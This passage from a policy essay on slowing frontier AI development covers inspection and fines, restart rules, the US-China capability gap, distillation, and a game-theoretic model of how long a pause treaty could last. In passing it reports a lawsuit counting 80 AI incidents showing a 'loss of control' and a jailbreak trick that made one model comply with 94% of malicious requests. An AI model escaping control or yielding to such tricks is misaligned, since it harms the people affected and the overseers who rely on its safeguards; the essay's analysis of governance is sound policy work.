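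Technology for proving how a model was trained is further off. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later ask the developer for a full training record and check that it matches. A 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, using chip features, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. According to the survey, some of the technology had yet to be built or tested under attack. A regulator that can demand records and question employees can start checking compliance within its own country before that technology is ready.

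### Would a fine outweigh a lead?

Inspections deter cheating only if the penalty is larger than the gain a company expects from cheating. To test whether the EU's maximum fine, usually 3% of the previous year's turnover, is large enough, suppose Anthropic breaks a rule and gains a three-month lead. Suppose also that the lead raises its sales by 10% for those three months and that half of the extra revenue is profit. At its third-quarter rate of sales, about $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would gain $0.85 billion.

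The table assumes that inspectors always catch the company and impose the maximum fine. It also assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales equal its third-quarter sales, which would put its 2026 turnover at about $50 billion.

| Situation | Gain from the lead | Maximum fine | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine based on 2025 turnover | $0.85 billion | $0.14 billion | The gain |
| Fine based on 2026 turnover | $0.85 billion | $1.5 billion | The fine |
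| The same, after sales have doubled | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion | The gain |
| The same, in a contest for a lasting prize of $1 trillion | About $50 billion | $1.5 billion | The gain |

The last row extends Gan's figures, in which a three-month lead would raise one company's chance of winning from 33% to about 38%. At those odds, a $1.5 billion fine deters cheating only if winning is worth less than about $30 billion, a small fraction of Anthropic's market value.

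Even in the second row, the fine no longer deters cheating if the chance of paying it falls below about 56%, or if the lead raises sales by more than about 18%. A sales gain of that size is plausible. If Anthropic's sales had doubled again in the third quarter instead of growing by 47%, they would have been 36% higher, and half that difference would be enough to make cheating profitable. A 3% fine could therefore deter a mature company from breaking the rules for a small commercial gain, but it would probably not deter a fast-growing one that expected to win a lasting advantage.

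Losing access to a market could cost a developer more than a fine. If Europe provides a fifth of Anthropic's sales (an assumption for illustration), a three-month exclusion would cost the company about $1.7 billion in profit at the third-quarter rate. The loss would grow with current sales, whereas a fine is based on the previous year's. But the AI Act mostly doesn't cover training and internal research.

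A regulator could instead order data-centre owners to withhold chips from a company's research for long enough to cancel the time it gained by cheating. Formula 1's time penalties work in a similar way, and the regulator would not have to put a price on the lead. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, a company that gained 30 days would have to lose 60 when caught to remove the average benefit of cheating. The regulator would have to leave the company enough chips to serve its customers and check that it was not using them for research.

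Lawsuits can also punish a company, but usually long after the event. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court could order OpenAI to pay, but it couldn't easily undo a lead over its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough by itself, because the companies' incentives would still differ from the public's.

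### More chips at the restart

If data-centre construction continues during a halt, companies restart with more chips than they had when they stopped. Suppose a developer plans a 120-day training run from 1 January 2027, and its compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. Without a halt, the run ends on 1 May. If a halt lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the company restarts with twice as many chips and can finish the same run in 60 days, on 30 August, so the six-month halt delays the model by only four months.

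The company could also use all its chips for the full 120 days, finishing on 29 October with a model trained on twice as much compute. If small-scale research had meanwhile made training 1.4 times as efficient, the effective compute would be 2.8 times the original amount. Safety researchers would face a larger jump in capability than any they had prepared for, although they would have had more time to prepare.

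A regulator could reduce the jump by limiting the size of the first run after the halt and allowing larger ones in stages. It could also cap the amount of compute used for research throughout. A cap on research's share of compute would be weaker, because research compute would still double every six months along with the total. Companies would probably rent their idle chips to customers during a halt, so they might have to turn customers away to restart at full scale.

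### Closing the gaps or preserving them

Trailing companies may catch up during a slowdown, depending on how it works. Suppose three companies reach a capability threshold two months apart. One rule stops each company at the threshold and lets them all continue on 1 September. Another makes each company wait 90 days after reaching it.

| Company | Reaches the threshold | Continues under the common date | Continues under the 90-day wait |
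|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 March | 1 September | 30 May |
| Second | 1 May | 1 September | 30 July |
| Third | 1 July | 1 September | 29 September |

The common date would remove a four-month lead, as the safety car does, while the 90-day wait would preserve it, as the virtual safety car does. A leader will therefore prefer the wait. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Trailing companies would prefer the common date and could complain that the wait protects the leader.

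A common date also leaves the companies level when they resume, and each may then be most tempted to cut precautions to get ahead. A regulator that closed the gaps between them would therefore need to keep a speed limit in place after the restart, like the safe speed both firms settle at in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 90-day wait is less likely to provoke a final sprint and gives the leader more reason to accept it, so it looks easier to agree on. But the regulator would have to know when each company reached the threshold, and a company could resume sooner by reporting an earlier date.

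### Who would say that it was safe to continue?

Each developer now decides for itself when to end a pause. OpenAI ended its September pause before METR and Redwood had verified its monitoring fixes. Embedded evaluators would know enough to judge whether a pause should end, but they may need time. On 8 May, METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and on 5 November it published its review of the same section of the August report. Each review took more than two months, which is longer than the median lead at the frontier.

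A government agency would have the authority to end a halt for everyone, and evaluators could supply the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who objects that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it off. Amodei would require the government to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model. The same process could cover restarts, with published conditions, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

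The conditions for ending a halt would depend on why it began. After an incident, the developer might have to identify the cause and show that outside testers cannot get around the fix. If a model had crossed a capability threshold, the agency could require a safety case that independent reviewers accept. Neither would prove that the danger had passed for good, so the agency could reasonably certify only the next step, such as a training run no larger than the last one before the halt, and require new evidence before anything bigger.

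## Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China

An American law could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it would not bind any company in China. Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a slowdown because they expect Chinese developers to use the time to catch up and then move ahead.

### What the United States could lose

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of that danger. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could do the work instead. An army could put new AI abilities into use within weeks. If a Chinese developer had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use a model that finds and combines software flaws by itself. A lead could also grow, since the best models speed up research on chips and on their own successors.

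Anthropic also argues from safety. It expects a close race to push developers in both countries to release models sooner and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 is now old, but Anthropic says more recent Chinese releases have similar weaknesses. A slowdown meant to make AI safer could therefore leave less careful developers at the frontier.

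Amodei accepts that this limits his own proposal. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals behind. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but a lead of a few weeks on benchmarks would be much less serious than a lasting one in automated research.

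### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. A December analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, seven months is about eight points.

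The estimates differ partly because they use different starting dates. Epoch AI counts from public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to allow for this, bringing its estimate to nine months. The estimates also depend on the test used, because Chinese models come closest to American ones on long programming tasks.

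The gap also changes with each release. In July, the month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China was catching up. By late November, after a run of American releases, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

New American restrictions may widen the US lead over China. Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has limited Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

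A larger gap might not make a slowdown easier to agree on. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian also thinks people in Washington overrate China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips.

### How Chinese developers follow American work

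For tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. It works through several channels:

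- **Distillation:** developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one.
- **Cheaper inputs:** they adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training data and RL tasks months later at a much lower price.
- **Leaks:** they learn from published research, conversations between researchers, and theft.
- **Chips:** they smuggle in American chips or rent them abroad.

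ChinaTalk bases its estimate of drafting on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. From how capability has grown with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese laboratories, which leaves them about 6.5 months behind. ChinaTalk therefore puts the lag without drafting at 13 to 14 months.

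The 13-month figure matches the observed lag, which is encouraging, but it could still be wrong because evidence on distillation is scarce. If Chinese researchers use their chips more efficiently than IFP assumes, less of their progress depends on American models. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

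Chinese companies have tried to copy American models on a large scale. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copied by 90 to 99%. The Business Times' sources say these safeguards have helped delay Chinese developer Z.AI's next flagship model.

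Copying may pick up again, since resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming work from being copied, because customers can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses.

### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government slows development by limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release their models.

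#### Restricted inputs

ChinaTalk concludes that restricted inputs would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. The 16-fold compute advantage in IFP's figures equals four doublings, each of which adds 3.25 months to the lead if all are worth the same. Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by roughly 3.25 months.

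| Compute American laboratories keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half of it | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

These leads would take time to emerge, because American companies would keep the models they already had. A 50% cut is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion, but a 75% cut may not be, depending on whether drafting is worth a fixed number of months or a share of the lead.

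A ban on automated research could slow American developers more. If AI accounts for most of the near doubling that METR found at Anthropic, a developer that gave up automated research for a year would lose several months of progress. Chinese developers could go on using their own models for research, though they would have less American work to follow.

#### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's example, drafting, or learning from American models, puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

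Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January 2027. If it releases the model at once, a Chinese company matches it seven months later, on 1 August. If the American company delays the release until 1 July, the date the Chinese company catches up depends on how much it needs the public release to learn from the American model.

| Share of drafting that requires a release | Date of the Chinese match | Time after the American model was finished | Time after its release |
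|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 February 2028 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Half | 1 November 2027 | 10 months | 4 months |
| None | 1 August 2027 | 7 months | 1 month |

In the first case, the gap between publicly available models stays at seven months, and the gap between finished models grows to 13. In the last case, the American company still builds its models seven months earlier but has the better product on sale for only one month. The actual outcome is probably between these two, because distillation requires access to a model, while theft and conversations between researchers do not. Delaying a release also gives thieves longer to steal the model unless the company protects it well.

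Delayed releases look safer for the American lead because they don't slow the development of new capabilities. For the same reason, they do little to slow recursive self-improvement inside the companies.

### What happens when a leader stops or slows

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of competing companies to two countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

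If the leader stops completely, Gan's first proposition gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, T is 1.59/0.132, or 12 months. The follower started only six months behind, but it takes twice as long to draw level because it has less and less to learn.

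The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag. Gan worked backwards from the two numbers to find that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. ChinaTalk's estimate that drafting halves China's lag also suggests that diffusion is important, but it doesn't confirm the 81%. Without any diffusion, the follower would catch up in about six months.

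Gan's second proposition is about a leader that slows without stopping. The leader keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it goes more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Even a leader that stays in front has less time to react as the gap narrows.

In Gan's example, the leader must put at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The leader can therefore slow down a lot, but not to the 0.06% that was best for three American companies with no foreign rival. At that share, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

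Some domestic rules could increase the danger. Gan tests one similar to Amodei's waiting period, in which researchers must use a model from a fixed number of months earlier. For the leader's AI alone, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower also racing, it raises the global probability from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. A steady limit works better, lowering the global probability to 41% if the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout.

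All these global figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the probability is 86% under the steady limit, compared with 99% when both countries race.

### How long an agreement could last

When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But their data centres keep growing, so the later a secret project starts, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the level where the leader paused. That leaves the other country less time to discover the project and respond, which is the clock Gan's title refers to.

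In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other catches it in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. The less time there is to catch a cheater, the more monitoring it takes to keep the chance that high. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains when both comply instead of racing.

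| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would enter it if monitoring cost twice as much. A country that needed two months to restart its own research could rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

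Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The model also assumes that passing the other country's frozen frontier is valuable in itself. In the main example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the end of the takeoff period first. Even when cheating isn't worthwhile on average, a country that tried it would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a single success would want much more monitoring than the model requires.

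#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is an ambitious proposal for an agreement of this kind. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

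With Gan's baseline numbers, cooperation would break down in the second year of that five-year pause. To avoid this, Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, larger gains from cooperation or slower growth in compute. Tilmanr and Schaeffer also mention a "Domestic-first Plan A", in which American companies slow down even if China won't make a deal.

Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group, proposes limiting compute by having factories stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones, while owners gradually retire the old chips. In Gan's model, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Its plan relies on a few suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing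 machines. China would have to cooperate or remain unable to build its own machines.

### Export controls and talks

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that they should not leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the two countries had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline could help them deal with an accident, but it doesn't limit training or let inspectors into data centres.

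Amodei welcomed the hotline and wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against model theft and distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic believes talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and it wants that lead to be 12 to 24 months.

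Critics think this approach makes cooperation less likely. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". China has some reason for suspicion, because a joint pause would preserve the American lead. The Toda Peace Institute argues that risks this large need a body with authority beyond any one coalition, and proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability.

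Gan's model supports part of each side's case. In the model, the leader can pause alone for 12 months. Halving the rate of diffusion extends that to 15.2 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead, which is closer to what chip controls do, extends it to 13.4 months. More time to respond also makes an agreement easier to sustain. But a country that expects to lose the race gains less from a pact that keeps it in second place. If the leader could expect 55% of the control over AI after a race instead of 50%, the agreement would last only 10.8 months. Chip controls could therefore give the United States more time to slow down alone, but give China less reason to join in.

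### What inspection required under START

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, nine years after talks began. Each country declared the number and location of its long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed 12 kinds of on-site inspection and permanent monitors outside plants that assembled mobile missiles. With few exceptions, neither country could encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

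A 1989 US government assessment, which Gan cites, divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Counting chips would help with the first. The second is harder, because whether a few thousand hidden chips mattered would depend on how efficient training methods had become. The third gets harder every month as the window Gan describes shrinks.

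Inspectors who read training records to check an AI pause could learn methods that help their own country catch up, whereas START inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this risk. If inspections spread these methods faster, China would need less time to overtake paused American developers, so the United States would have to detect cheating sooner.
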